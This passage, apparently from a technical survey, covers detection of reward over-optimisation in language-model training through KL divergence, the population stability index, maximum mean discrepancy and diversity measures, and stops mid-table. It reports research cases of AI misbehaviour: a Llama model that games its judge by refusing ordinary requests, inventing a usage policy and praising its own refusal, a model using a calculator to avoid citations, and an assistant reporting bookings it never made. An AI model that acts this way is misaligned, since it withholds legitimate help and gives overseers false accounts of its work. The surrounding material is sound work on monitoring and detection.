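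*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyses training on automatically checked answers, notes that a KL penalty limits how much the model changes but not the direction of the change. During penalised training, KL levels off when the penalty balances the incentive to raise the proxy score. This can happen before or after true quality peaks, so a level KL reading does not rule out over-optimisation.

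### Direct preference methods

Direct preference optimisation doesn't use a separate reward model, so it has no proxy score that could visibly diverge from quality. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that it still over-optimises. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using this method and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, that have different loss functions. For each method, they tried seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the model near π0. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

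These win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a loose constraint tended to peak after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse while KL kept rising. A developer who trains for one full pass through the data and tests only the final model could easily miss the best version.

Neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking preferred replies above rejected ones was closely related to the win rate, so these statistics gave little warning of over-optimisation. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible link between ranking accuracy and quality.

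Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the best-of-n shape, fitted about equally well, so these data do not show which formula is right. *RePO* (2025), which presents a preference method that needs no reference model, also finds a hump and fits the same kind of curve, but uses the average margin between preferred and rejected replies in place of KL.

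Here too, the KL divergence at which quality starts to decline depends on the method and the model. IPO generally produced a smaller KL divergence than the other two methods at the same setting. It also over-optimised less, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. The models with 1 billion parameters reached much higher KL, and their quality started to decline almost immediately. This differs from Gao and colleagues' finding that the size of the language model hardly matters. A likely reason is that in direct methods the language model also serves as the reward model, so a smaller model is also a worse proxy.

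Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to behaviour that preference data don't constrain. Suppose two employees of the support company judge the same pair of replies, and one prefers A and the other B. If the reference model gave A and B equally often, the loss is lowest when the updated model does too. A model that gives each reply half the time meets this condition, but so does one that almost always gives a third reply, which nobody has judged, and gives A and B equally rarely.

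In a small simulated task, all three methods moved probability towards sequences that were not in the data. This would greatly increase KL divergence unless the reference model already produced those sequences often.

### Repeated rounds of training

Companies often collect new preferences on the updated model's replies, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve would predict for k rounds that each cover a distance of d/k:

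R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. The peak then moves to k times the original d, with k times the gain. Four rounds would allow 16 times the KL and bring four times the improvement.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training on a small Pythia model, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. After one round, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. After four rounds, gold scores stayed positive even at high KL in the runs where they retrained the reward model on new data and restarted from the original model. A KL of 200 nats could therefore go with either a collapse in quality or a useful improvement, depending on the round.

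The improvement was far from proportional to the number of rounds, and for most methods the gains shrank after the third round. The most reliable method restarted each round from the original model and trained the reward model on all preferences collected so far. Distances do not accumulate across rounds with restarts, so the formula does not strictly apply to this method. When each round instead continued from the previous round's model, the distances did accumulate, but the model failed to recover after over-optimising in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

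### Training without a KL penalty

Developers often train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, using automatic checks of the final answer. The dominant algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), originally included a KL penalty. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some researchers have advocated dropping the penalty since 2025 because they consider it unnecessarily conservative for long reasoning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the work on the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples of training without it. Without the penalty, training doesn't need the reference model's probabilities, so a developer who wants to measure KL divergence has to compute it separately.

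In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a modern version of the gold-model experiment, using GRPO without a penalty. The models they trained had 4 to 8 billion parameters and answered directly, but some of the judges reasoned before scoring the answers. The researchers trained these smaller judges on scores from the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The smaller judges then supplied the rewards.

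With judges that did not reason, the gold judge's scores again rose and then fell, while most models eventually got the highest possible score, 9, from the judge they were training against. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but neither they nor an added KL penalty prevented it. Liu and colleagues tracked quality by training step, so their curves show how long the improvement lasted but not the KL divergence at which it ended.

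Gold scores kept rising with judges that reasoned before scoring and had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. However, when the researchers read the replies, they found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and add an assessment praising its refusal. It did this in all of the roughly 100 examples they inspected. The gold judge still rated these replies highly after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. The same model beat a Gemini 2.0 Flash baseline about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

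Gao and colleagues had expected their curves to break down once models could manipulate the proxy, and here the manipulation also inflated the measure of true quality. If the original model would write such a reply to an essay request less than once in a million times, and the updated model always does, the KL divergence on those requests is at least 13.8 nats. That figure would have given the researchers a reason to read the replies when both judges' scores improved, though it would not have shown that the replies were bad.

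## The population stability index on binned output features

Counting refusals would have exposed the Llama model that learned to refuse ordinary requests, and it requires no access to the model's probabilities. The population stability index (PSI) uses such counts to measure the distance between a model's replies before and after an update. A developer picks a feature of the replies, such as length, divides its range into bins, and compares the share of replies in each bin before and after.

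Banks use PSI to monitor credit scorecards, models that predict whether a borrower will default. A bank may have to wait 12 months to learn whether a prediction was right, so in the meantime it checks whether its current customers still resemble the ones it used to build the scorecard (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, 2023). A chatbot developer instead keeps the prompts fixed and looks for changes in the model. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), PSI has become a standard part of industrial tools for monitoring language models.

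### The formula and an example

Let q be the reference model's share of replies in a bin and p the updated model's share. Then

PSI = sum over bins of (p − q) · ln(p/q).

Multiplying out the bracket gives

PSI = sum of p · ln(p/q) + sum of q · ln(q/p),

which is the KL divergence in both directions added together, computed over bins instead of whole replies. Swapping the two models therefore leaves PSI unchanged. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace this sum to the statistician Harold Jeffreys and the name to E. M. Lewis's *Introduction to Credit Scoring* (1994).

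Suppose the support company sorts replies into three lengths and tries two updates.

| Reply length | q | p, update A | Term | p, update B | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 words | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.022 | 0.3 | 0.102 |
| 100 to 200 words | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Over 200 words | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.041 | 0.4 | 0.139 |
| PSI | | | 0.063 | | 0.241 |

Update B moves twice as many replies as update A, but its PSI is nearly four times as high, because PSI grows roughly with the square of the shift for small changes.

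By convention, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 indicates a material change. Update A would need no action. Update B, which doubles the share of long replies, would call for investigation, with a PSI just under 0.25.

### Where the cut-offs come from

The cut-offs come from an example in Lewis's book. Potgieter and colleagues point out that Lewis did not connect the cut-offs to any defined size of shift or to sampling error. In the dissertation *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) notes that people use them without reference to the rates of false alarms and missed changes.

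Sampling noise makes PSI positive even if the model has not changed. If the reference shares are known exactly and the n new replies are independent, n times PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom one less than the number of bins. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) reports simulations of an unchanged population with equal bins. In these simulations, 95% of PSI values lay below about 9.5/n with five bins, 16.9/n with ten and 30.2/n with twenty. These limits double if the reference shares also come from a sample of n replies.

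For the three length bins, the doubled limit is about 12/n. With 100 replies from each model it is 0.12, so update A's 0.063 could easily be noise. With 1,000 replies each it is 0.012, and the same 0.063 is clear evidence of a change.

Fixed PSI cut-offs ignore sample size and the number of bins. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 from an unchanged population, and PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of them with ten bins but in only 2% with five. It never reached 0.25 in samples of 200. They also simulated a shift with a true PSI of 0.1, and the estimate almost never exceeded 0.25 in samples of 500. An accurate estimate of 0.1 should fall below 0.25, although they treat this result as a failure to detect a moderate shift. The problem with the 0.25 cut-off is that nobody has shown that a shift of 0.1 is harmless.

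Significance tests have the opposite weakness. Du Pisanie and Visagie simulated 100,000 customers in ten equal groups, then moved 0.5% of them from one group to another. The PSI of this shift is only 0.0005, but the test detected it more than 99.9% of the time. Almost any update changes a language model's outputs slightly, so a significance test will flag it given enough replies.

Both research groups therefore propose testing whether a shift exceeds a tolerance. Potgieter and colleagues recommend a tolerance proportional to the sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. In their examples, the tolerance is about 2 borrowers in a grade of 10 when the bank has 50 borrowers, and 15 in a grade of 500 when it has 10,000. Their test would therefore again flag small changes in large samples. Du Pisanie and Visagie instead let the business set a fixed limit on the largest relative change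 in any bin. A chatbot developer could base such a limit on the shifts that harmless updates produce.

Relative changes matter because PSI gives little weight to rare behaviour. In the Meta experiment, farewells rose almost fourfold, but PSI is only 0.029 when replies are split into two bins, those with "bye" and those without.

### Which features to bin

A developer can bin any feature that a program or classifier can extract from the text, and each feature could reveal a different kind of Goodhart drift.

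| Feature | Possible bins | Drift it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ranges of word counts | Padding that raises the reward without adding information |
| Refusals | Refuses, partly complies, complies | Fewer justified refusals, or needless refusals that a judge rewards |
| Hedging | Number of expressions of doubt | A confident tone replacing honest uncertainty |
| Topic | Parcels, payments, refunds, other | Digressions into subjects that the proxy over-rewards |
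| Tool calls | None, order lookup, refund, web search | Skipped checks, or calls that only make an answer look researched |
| Proxy score | Ranges of scores | Replies piling up at the top of the scale |

Length has the best-documented link to over-optimisation. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes how preference models often favour longer replies even when the extra text adds little, and examines their bias towards lists, jargon and vague statements. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that training on preferences lengthens a model's outputs, and argues that correcting a length bias can redirect the optimisation to other features, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence. A stable length histogram is therefore weak evidence against over-optimisation if the developer penalised length during training.

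Testing the reward model before the update can help a developer choose which features to track. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, scores pairs of replies that differ in only one respect, such as a hedged and an authoritative version of the same content. If the authoritative version consistently scores higher, hedging is worth tracking in its own histogram. The paper recommends at least 30 pairs per feature.

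Measuring refusals requires several replies per prompt, because the same model may refuse on one attempt and comply on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) draws 20 replies per prompt with different random seeds and temperatures, and treats a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of them fall into the same category. As with KL divergence, both models should use the same sampling settings.

*Agent Drift* (2026) uses a chi-squared statistic closely related to PSI to compare how often a system calls each tool in successive time windows. Each tool needs its own bin. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the deceptive behaviours that earlier research had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. If calculator calls replace searches, a histogram that records only whether the model used a tool will not change.

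A developer also has to think of a feature before counting it. OpenAI included "goblin" and "gremlin" in its check of GPT-5.1's verbal habits because a safety researcher had come across a few uses of the words and asked for them to be included. A later search of training data for GPT-5.5 also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Separate histograms are better than one combined score because some features can change while others stay the same. In tests of a Claude model under a fixed identifier, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of its measurements had halved while a related one had not changed. But more histograms mean more false alarms. With 20 features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a harmless update will trigger one alarm on average.

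Old logs are a poor baseline even for length. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked the answers of 40 models whose versions had not changed, and only 8 had a stable answer length. One GPT-4 snapshot's answers became 4% shorter per month, after adjusting for prompt length and other factors. The paper uses these trends to look for changes in how providers run the models, although changes in what users ask could also contribute. This is another reason to run both models on the same prompts at the same time.

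Those prompts should resemble real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by researchers at OpenAI, estimates how often a model will misbehave after release. For behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, its estimates were more accurate than those from deliberately challenging prompts in all four comparisons. They were also more accurate than the previous model's production rates in 8 of 11 comparisons.

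### What binning loses

Binning can only hide differences between two models. KL divergence is the average evidence a reply gives about which model wrote it, and a reader can take in that evidence in two steps, first learning the bin and then reading the reply. By the chain rule, the two amounts add up:

KL over replies = KL over bins + average KL within bins.

The KL divergence over replies equals the KL over bins plus the average KL within bins. That average cannot be negative, so the KL over bins cannot exceed the KL over replies. The same holds with the two models swapped, and PSI is the sum of the two directions over bins, so it cannot exceed the sum of the two full divergences. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot add evidence about which distribution they came from. The bound applies to the true bin shares, and sampling noise can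 still push an estimate above it.

Binning preserves all the information about the shift only if the density ratio is the same for every reply within each bin. Otherwise, PSI does not measure changes within bins. In the earlier parcel example, one bin for each kind of reply gives a PSI of 0.62, far above the highest cut-off. If the company bins by length instead, and the replies that trace the parcel are as long as the farewells that replace them, PSI is 0.

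Du Pisanie and Visagie give a similar example with ten bins that each held 10% of a population. After a shift, the bins alternately hold 5% and 15%, and PSI is 0.275. Merging neighbouring bins in pairs gives five bins that each hold 20%, as they would have before the shift, so PSI falls to 0. Finer bins would reveal more but are noisier, as the higher limits for twenty bins show. Du Pisanie and colleagues advise banks to test the ungrouped data as well, since the data can shift while the groups remain stable.

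Binning the proxy score hides the change that matters most here, because good replies and replies that exploit the proxy can share a bin. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows this for automatic checkers that either accept or reject an answer. The expected reward depends only on the share of answers accepted, regardless of how many of those are correct. Suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 70% after an update, and wrong answers that the checker accepted made up 10% of all answers before it. If that share stays at 10%, accepted correct answers rise from 50% to 60% of all answers. If it rises to 28%, they fall to 42%. PSI is 0.044 in both cases.

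### Empty bins

PSI is infinite if a bin contains replies from one model but none from the other. With samples, this can happen because a behaviour is new, has disappeared, or is rare and absent from one sample by chance.

Potgieter and colleagues' version of the formula leaves out any bin that is empty in the new sample. This keeps PSI finite but can hide a serious loss. In the earlier example, where an update removes every failed-payment warning, the formula omits the warning bin. The other bin grows from 90% to 100%, which gives a PSI of only 0.011.

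Another remedy is to add half a reply to every bin's count before calculating the shares, but PSI then depends heavily on sample size. For the missing warnings, it is 0.54 with 1,000 replies from each model and 1.00 with 100,000. Merging the empty bin with a neighbour avoids an infinite PSI but hides the fact that a category has vanished.

A developer should report bins that are empty for one model separately, with the counts, and read some of the other model's replies in those bins. If none of 1,000 replies from the reference model fall in a bin, the model may still produce such replies occasionally. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.3% would be absent from a sample of that size about 5% of the time.

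### Evidence on over-optimisation

No published study appears to test PSI directly as a warning of proxy over-optimisation. Support for this use comes from its mathematics, its use in banking, and evidence that some countable features change when developers optimise a proxy. None of this shows how often a PSI alarm would precede a fall in true quality.

The closest experiment, in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), uses statistics other than PSI. One detector uses KL divergence to compare proxy reward with performance on the true objective. Another tracks the correlation between the two over windows of 50 time steps and raises an alarm if it falls more than 0.5 below its expected value. Both detectors need a measure of true quality, whereas PSI is meant to work without one.

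## Maximum mean discrepancy and two-sample tests on model outputs

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole replies, whereas a histogram covers only the features that a developer thought to count. MMD requires only a rule for scoring how similar two replies are, so a company can compute it from text alone, without either model's probabilities. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, used it to test whether two samples come from the same distribution.

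### From similar replies to a distance

The similarity rule is a function k, the kernel, which takes two replies and returns a number. In effect, a kernel turns each reply into a list of features and multiplies the two lists together. The squared MMD between the updated and reference models is

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) between models π and π0 is the average value of the kernel k for two replies from π, plus its average for two replies from π0, minus twice its average for one reply from each.

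The squared maximum mean discrepancy is the squared distance between the average features of replies from π and those of replies from π0. If the models behave alike, replies from π resemble replies from π0 as much as they resemble other replies from π, so this distance is close to zero.

In the earlier parcel example, the strictest kernel gives 1 if two replies are identical and 0 otherwise. Two replies from the reference model match with probability 0.46, two from the updated model with probability 0.34, and one from each with probability 0.31. The squared MMD is therefore 0.46 + 0.34 − 0.62 = 0.18. If another kernel gives tracing the parcel and saying goodbye a similarity of 0.9, perhaps because both replies apologise and mention the parcel, the squared MMD drops to 0.018, although the models are the same.

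To estimate it, a developer draws n replies u from π0 and n replies v from π, and computes

[sum of k(uᵢ, uⱼ) + sum of k(vᵢ, vⱼ)] / (n(n − 1)) − 2 · [sum of k(uᵢ, vⱼ)] / n².

The first two sums leave out the pairs that match a reply with itself, which makes the estimate unbiased. It can be slightly negative when the models are close. Including those pairs raises the estimate, so with the strict kernel, two samples of ten replies from the same reference model would give 0.108 on average, more than half the real difference in the example.

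### The permutation test

A permutation test checks whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce. The developer pools the replies, repeatedly shuffles the labels that record which model wrote each one, and recomputes the estimate after each shuffle. If the models are identical, the labels are arbitrary, and the estimate from the real labels should be similar to those from the shuffled labels. The p-value is the share of labellings, including the real one, that give an estimate at least as high as the original estimate.

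Suppose the developer draws four replies from each model to one prompt. The reference model traces the parcel every time, and the updated model says goodbye every time. There are 70 ways to split eight replies into two groups of four, and only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give an estimate this high, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. With three replies from each model, the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, so the test can't reach significance at the 5% level however much the model has changed.

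Using more prompts lets the test reach smaller p-values without more replies per prompt. The developer sets the kernel to zero for replies to different prompts, so that MMD² compares replies only within each prompt, and shuffles labels only within each prompt. If the replies change completely on two prompts, with three replies from each model per prompt, 4 of the 400 possible labellings are as extreme as the real one, and the p-value is 0.01.

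Real samples have too many possible labellings to try them all, so developers typically use about 1,000 random shuffles. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes a test that needs no shuffles and is hundreds of times faster, but it loses a factor of about √2 in power, the probability of detecting a difference that exists.

### What a characteristic kernel promises

A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A common example is the Gaussian kernel,

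k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²),

where a and b are the feature vectors of two replies and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With a characteristic kernel, the power of the test against any fixed difference approaches 1 as the samples grow.

This guarantee applies only to the features, which may leave out part of the text. If a program converts two different replies into the same vector, no kernel on those vectors can tell them apart. The guarantee also doesn't set a sufficient sample size. According to *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024), the test's power in reasonably large samples depends on the squared MMD divided by the standard deviation of its estimate. A kernel that responds to every difference may therefore still miss the important one if its response is small relative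 to the noise.

A very small σ makes each reply resemble only itself, so the test gives no information unless replies repeat, while a very large σ makes all replies look alike, so little besides a shift in the average vector affects the result. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out that squared MMD values from different kernels are not comparable, so the raw distances do not show which σ is better. The paper compares kernels by their power instead.

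### Testing language-model APIs

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies MMD to text from companies that sell access to language models. Such a company might quantise a model (store its weights at lower precision) to save money, or watermark its outputs by adding a hidden statistical pattern to the choice of words. Customers would have to detect these changes from the text alone.

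Their preferred kernel, the Hamming kernel, pads the shorter of two replies with a special symbol and counts the positions at which both have the same token. It is not characteristic, because the resulting MMD depends only on how often each token occurs at each position. Suppose one model answers "refund approved" half the time and "claim denied" half the time, while another splits its answers evenly between "refund denied" and "claim approved". Both models use each word equally often at each position, so the Hamming MMD between them is zero.

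The Hamming test still worked much better than a test using a characteristic kernel that counts only identical replies. On one set of prompts, the Hamming test detected 4-bit quantisation 93% of the time, while the other test detected it 5% of the time. At 50 tokens per reply, two replies are rarely identical, so the characteristic kernel has almost nothing to count.

The main experiment used 25 Wikipedia extracts in five languages as prompts, with an average of 10 replies per prompt from each model. The Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% significance level, but the results varied widely between models.

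| Model | Watermark | 4-bit quantisation | 8-bit quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

The test also detected fine-tuning, which is closer to the updates that concern a chatbot developer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples with a small learning rate. After one pass through the data, or 42 training steps, the test's power was above 50%. This held even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts were Wikipedia extracts.

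They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. The size of the difference, measured by the Hamming MMD, explained about 39% of the variation in the absolute accuracy difference on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It did not predict whether accuracy would be higher or lower, since some endpoints with a measurable difference scored higher than the original model. In other cases, the distance between two versions was large because both failed in different ways, one with incorrect code and the other with nonsense.

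*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found the same test much less reliable. For smaller quantised models, power stayed below 20% and was usually close to the test's 5% false-alarm rate. This fits the 8% for Llama-3.1 8B in the table, but not the 79% for Llama-3 8B. A developer therefore can't assume that a test that works on one model will work on another of similar size.

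For larger models, power also dropped to about 5% when only a fifth of the replies came from the quantised version. Much of this loss follows from the formula for MMD². If a share ε of replies comes from a different distribution, the average features move by ε times the full distance, so MMD² shrinks to ε² of its full value, which is 4% for a fifth of replies.

Cai and colleagues also warn that the same model can look different when run on different software, even at a reputable provider such as Together.ai. They give no figures, and all of Together.ai's endpoints passed Gao, Liang and Guestrin's audit. The numerical differences between programs described earlier make the risk plausible, but its size is uncertain. As with KL divergence, the remedy is to run both models on the same software.

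### Tool choices and linguistic features

Agents, which are models that act by calling tools, can be compared by their tool choices, which are simpler to compare than text. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 tasks, each with several equally suitable tools, such as three ways to create a calendar entry. They recorded which tool each model chose in 50 attempts at each task. Their kernel is 1 if two attempts at the same task used the same tool and 0 otherwise, so MMD² is proportional to the sum of squared differences between two models' tool frequencies. The sum can be split by task to show where the models differ.

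The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and never found a difference when a model was compared with itself. In another experiment, the researchers left five models unchanged and added a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the user's message. They tried a single space, a short standard sentence and a longer customer-service prompt.

| Test | False rejections out of 15 |
|---|---|
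| Hamming kernel on text | 10 |
| Kernel on text embeddings | 3 |
| Kernel on tool choices | 1 |

An embedding is a list of numbers that another model produces from a text, with similar meanings placed close together. A single space in the system prompt made the Hamming test reject three of the five models. These rejections count as errors only because the test was meant to identify the weights, and the text may really have changed. A system prompt that changes the replies could matter as much as new weights to a company whose customers read those replies.

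Conversely, a test on tool choices would miss a decline that appears only in the text. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, an honest assistant could have made the same tool calls as the one that reported bookings it had not made.

The *AgentProv* results also show how quickly the signal fades when a change affects only some replies. The statistic was 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ when GPT-4o-mini answered every request in place of GPT-4o, 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ when it answered 30% of them, and 0.75 × 10⁻⁵ when it answered none, which is the background noise. After subtracting that background, 30% substitution left about 8% of the full signal, close to the 9% predicted by squaring the share of requests substituted. The test no longer detected the substitution when that share fell to 50%.

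*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) tests one linguistic feature at a time. The features include sentiment, variety of vocabulary, and dictionary-based scores for emotional tone and language associated with high social status. Each is compared using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions and, unlike the population stability index, needs no bins. In the earlier length example, update B reduces the share of replies under 100 words from 50% to 30%, so the gap is at least 0.20. The 5% significance threshold is about 0.19 with 100 replies from each model and about 0.06 with 1,000.

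They generated 2,000 fictional reviews with each of several OpenAI models, along with news stories and tweets, and found that simple features could distinguish the models. To limit false alarms across many features, they divided the significance level by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). They also used Fisher's method, which combines the p-values into one but assumes that the tests are independent. Sentiment and emotional tone clearly overlap, so a developer who combined their p-values this way would overstate the evidence.

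These tests are relevant to over-optimisation because an update can make replies slightly warmer on average without making any single reply look strange. Dima and colleagues considered a similar case, in which an attacker's hidden instructions shift the overall sentiment of the replies.

### Finding where the replies differ

The auditing tests check whether two models differ, but a developer who has just updated a model already knows they do. The Hamming test could detect 42 steps of training on unrelated data, so a significant result after months of tuning is almost no evidence of over-optimisation. The developer needs to know which replies have become more common and which rarer.

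MMD provides this through its witness function. For any reply y,

w(y) = average k(y, replies from π) − average k(y, replies from π0).

The score is high for replies typical of the updated model and low for replies typical of the reference model. In the parcel example with the strict kernel, saying goodbye scores 0.3, asking for the order number scores 0, and tracing the parcel scores −0.3. The average score of the updated model's replies minus that of the reference model's is MMD², here 0.18. The developer can sort replies by score and read those at both ends. The farewells would be at the top, and the help that customers no longer get would be at the bottom. This works even for a pure reweighting, because a reply doesn't have to be new to score highly.

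The witness function also works better for rare changes. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) analyses a sample in which a small share ε of items comes from a different source. The gap in average witness score between those items and the rest shrinks in proportion to ε, while MMD² shrinks in proportion to ε². If 2% of replies change, MMD² falls to 0.04% of its value under a complete change, but the gap in witness scores falls only to 2%. Sampling noise can still hide a gap of that size.

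Computing MMD² for each prompt and then averaging also helps detect changes that affect few prompts. If an update changes the replies to 2% of prompts, this average is 2% of the mean MMD² on those prompts, whereas pooling all replies before computing MMD² gives at most 0.04% of that mean.

Estimates of the witness function are poor in high dimensions. *Model Criticism in Latent Space* (2017) repeats the advice to reduce the number of dimensions first. Another option is to learn the function. *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (2019) trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart, uses its score as the witness, and runs the test on held-out data. A support company could train such a classifier on old and new replies, then read the replies it classifies with the most certainty. The classifier will rely on whatever separates the models most easily, which may be a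 harmless change of format.

Choosing features linked to the proxy makes harmless differences less likely to dominate the test. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the internal representations of a specially trained reward model. Its method calculates the mean and spread of these representations for the reference model's replies, then measures the share of the updated model's replies that lie improbably far from that mean. In the paper's experiments, this share rose when reward hacking appeared. The method would be weak at detecting reweighting because it counts only outliers, and an evasive reply that the reference model often gave would not become an outlier by becoming more common.

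In their repeated-training experiment, Wolf and colleagues used MMD to compare the distributions of proxy and gold scores. They did this every 300 training steps on 2,000 prompts, after standardising both sets of scores. This comparison can reveal disagreement among the highest-scoring replies that an average would hide, but it requires gold scores.

### String and embedding kernels on three kinds of decline

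The system-prompt experiment compares string and embedding kernels on unchanged models, so how the two kernels would compare on over-optimised models has to be inferred from their design.

Sycophancy usually changes the wording of many replies in the same direction. A Hamming kernel will detect it easily if the updated model starts every reply with "Great question!", because the same tokens appear at the same positions. If the praise varies in wording and position, the effect is spread thinly over many tokens. An embedding kernel can group differently worded compliments if the embedding reflects tone. But many embeddings mainly reflect the subject of a text, which is nearly the same for both models when they answer the same prompt.

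Both kernels have difficulty detecting false claims. "Your refund has been approved" and "Your refund has been rejected" differ by one word, and an embedding may place them close together because they concern the same event. The squared MMD then shrinks, as it did in the parcel example, where a similarity of 0.9 reduced it by nine tenths. The Hamming kernel registers the changed word but gives it no more weight than any other word.

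Length can dominate the Hamming result. Suppose the reference model's replies always end after 150 tokens and the updated model's after 200. At each of the 50 extra positions, the reference model always has padding and the updated model never does, so these positions add at least 50 to MMD². If the updated model also gives the wrong refund status in half of its replies, and the status is a single token in a fixed position, that adds 0.5. The extra length therefore adds at least a hundred times as much to MMD² as the false statements do. If the developer compares only the first 50 tokens, as in the main API experiment, the change in length has no effect. An embedding kernel may respond only slightly to extra length if the added text repeats earlier content.

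A finer embedding will not necessarily help. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on four kinds of language-model embedding, with 10,000 replies from each model version, to distinguish quantised models from the originals. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. The classifiers labelled single replies, which is harder than comparing whole samples, but the result shows that embeddings may capture little of the differences a string kernel can sometimes detect.

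To detect false claims, the support company would do better to base the kernel on the claim itself. It could record whether each reply confirms a refund and whether the payment system approved one, and give two replies a similarity of 1 only if they agree on both. A rise in false confirmations would then have its full effect on the MMD, whatever the replies' wording or length. Gao, Liang and Guestrin describe the extreme version, a kernel that records only whether an automatic checker accepts the answer, which turns MMD into a test for a difference in accuracy. A kernel of this kind would measure quality on the behaviour the company chose to check, but would not warn of declines it did not anticipate.

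## Output diversity as a warning sign

KL divergence, the population stability index and maximum mean discrepancy compare two models' outputs. A diversity measure scores how varied one model's outputs are, and the developer compares the scores from before and after an update. The developer therefore needs to keep only the score from the reference model, not its outputs. But two models can have the same diversity score and no replies in common.

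Entropy, for example, is the average of −log p over a model's outputs, where p is the probability of each output. In the earlier parcel example, the reference model has an entropy of 0.90 nats. The updated model gives its three replies almost equally often, so its entropy is 1.09 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10. The update made the assistant worse and its outputs more diverse.

### Measuring variety

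For real replies, developers usually compute entropy token by token. At position t it is

H_t = −sum over tokens a of π(a|x, y<t) · log π(a|x, y<t),

which is zero when the model is certain of the next token. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages H_t over the tokens of each reply, then over replies and prompts. The calculation needs the updated model's probabilities but not the reference model's. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that entropy estimated on training prompts carried over well to unseen ones, so a developer can often read it from the training logs.

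Other measures can be computed from text alone. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of replies, divided by the total number of such sequences. BLEU, a machine translation score, measures how many of a text's word sequences also occur in reference texts. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score of each reply against the others, so a high value means low diversity. Embedding distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between two replies' embeddings, averaged over all pairs. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different replies, which ranges from 1 if all K replies are identical to K if they are all unrelated.

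Suppose the support company draws three replies from each model to a customer whose parcel is late.

| Reference model | Updated model |
|---|---|
| I will trace your parcel | Sorry about that, take care |
| I will refund your order | Apologies, have a lovely day |
| I will replace your parcel | So sorry, goodbye for now |

Each set has 15 words. The reference model's set has 8 different words, so its distinct-1 is 8/15, or 0.53. The updated model's set has 14, so its distinct-1 is 14/15, or 0.93. Suppose the embedding similarity is 0.6 for each pair of reference replies, because they offer different remedies, and 0.9 for each pair of updated replies, because they all apologise and end the conversation.

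| Measure | Reference model | Updated model | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
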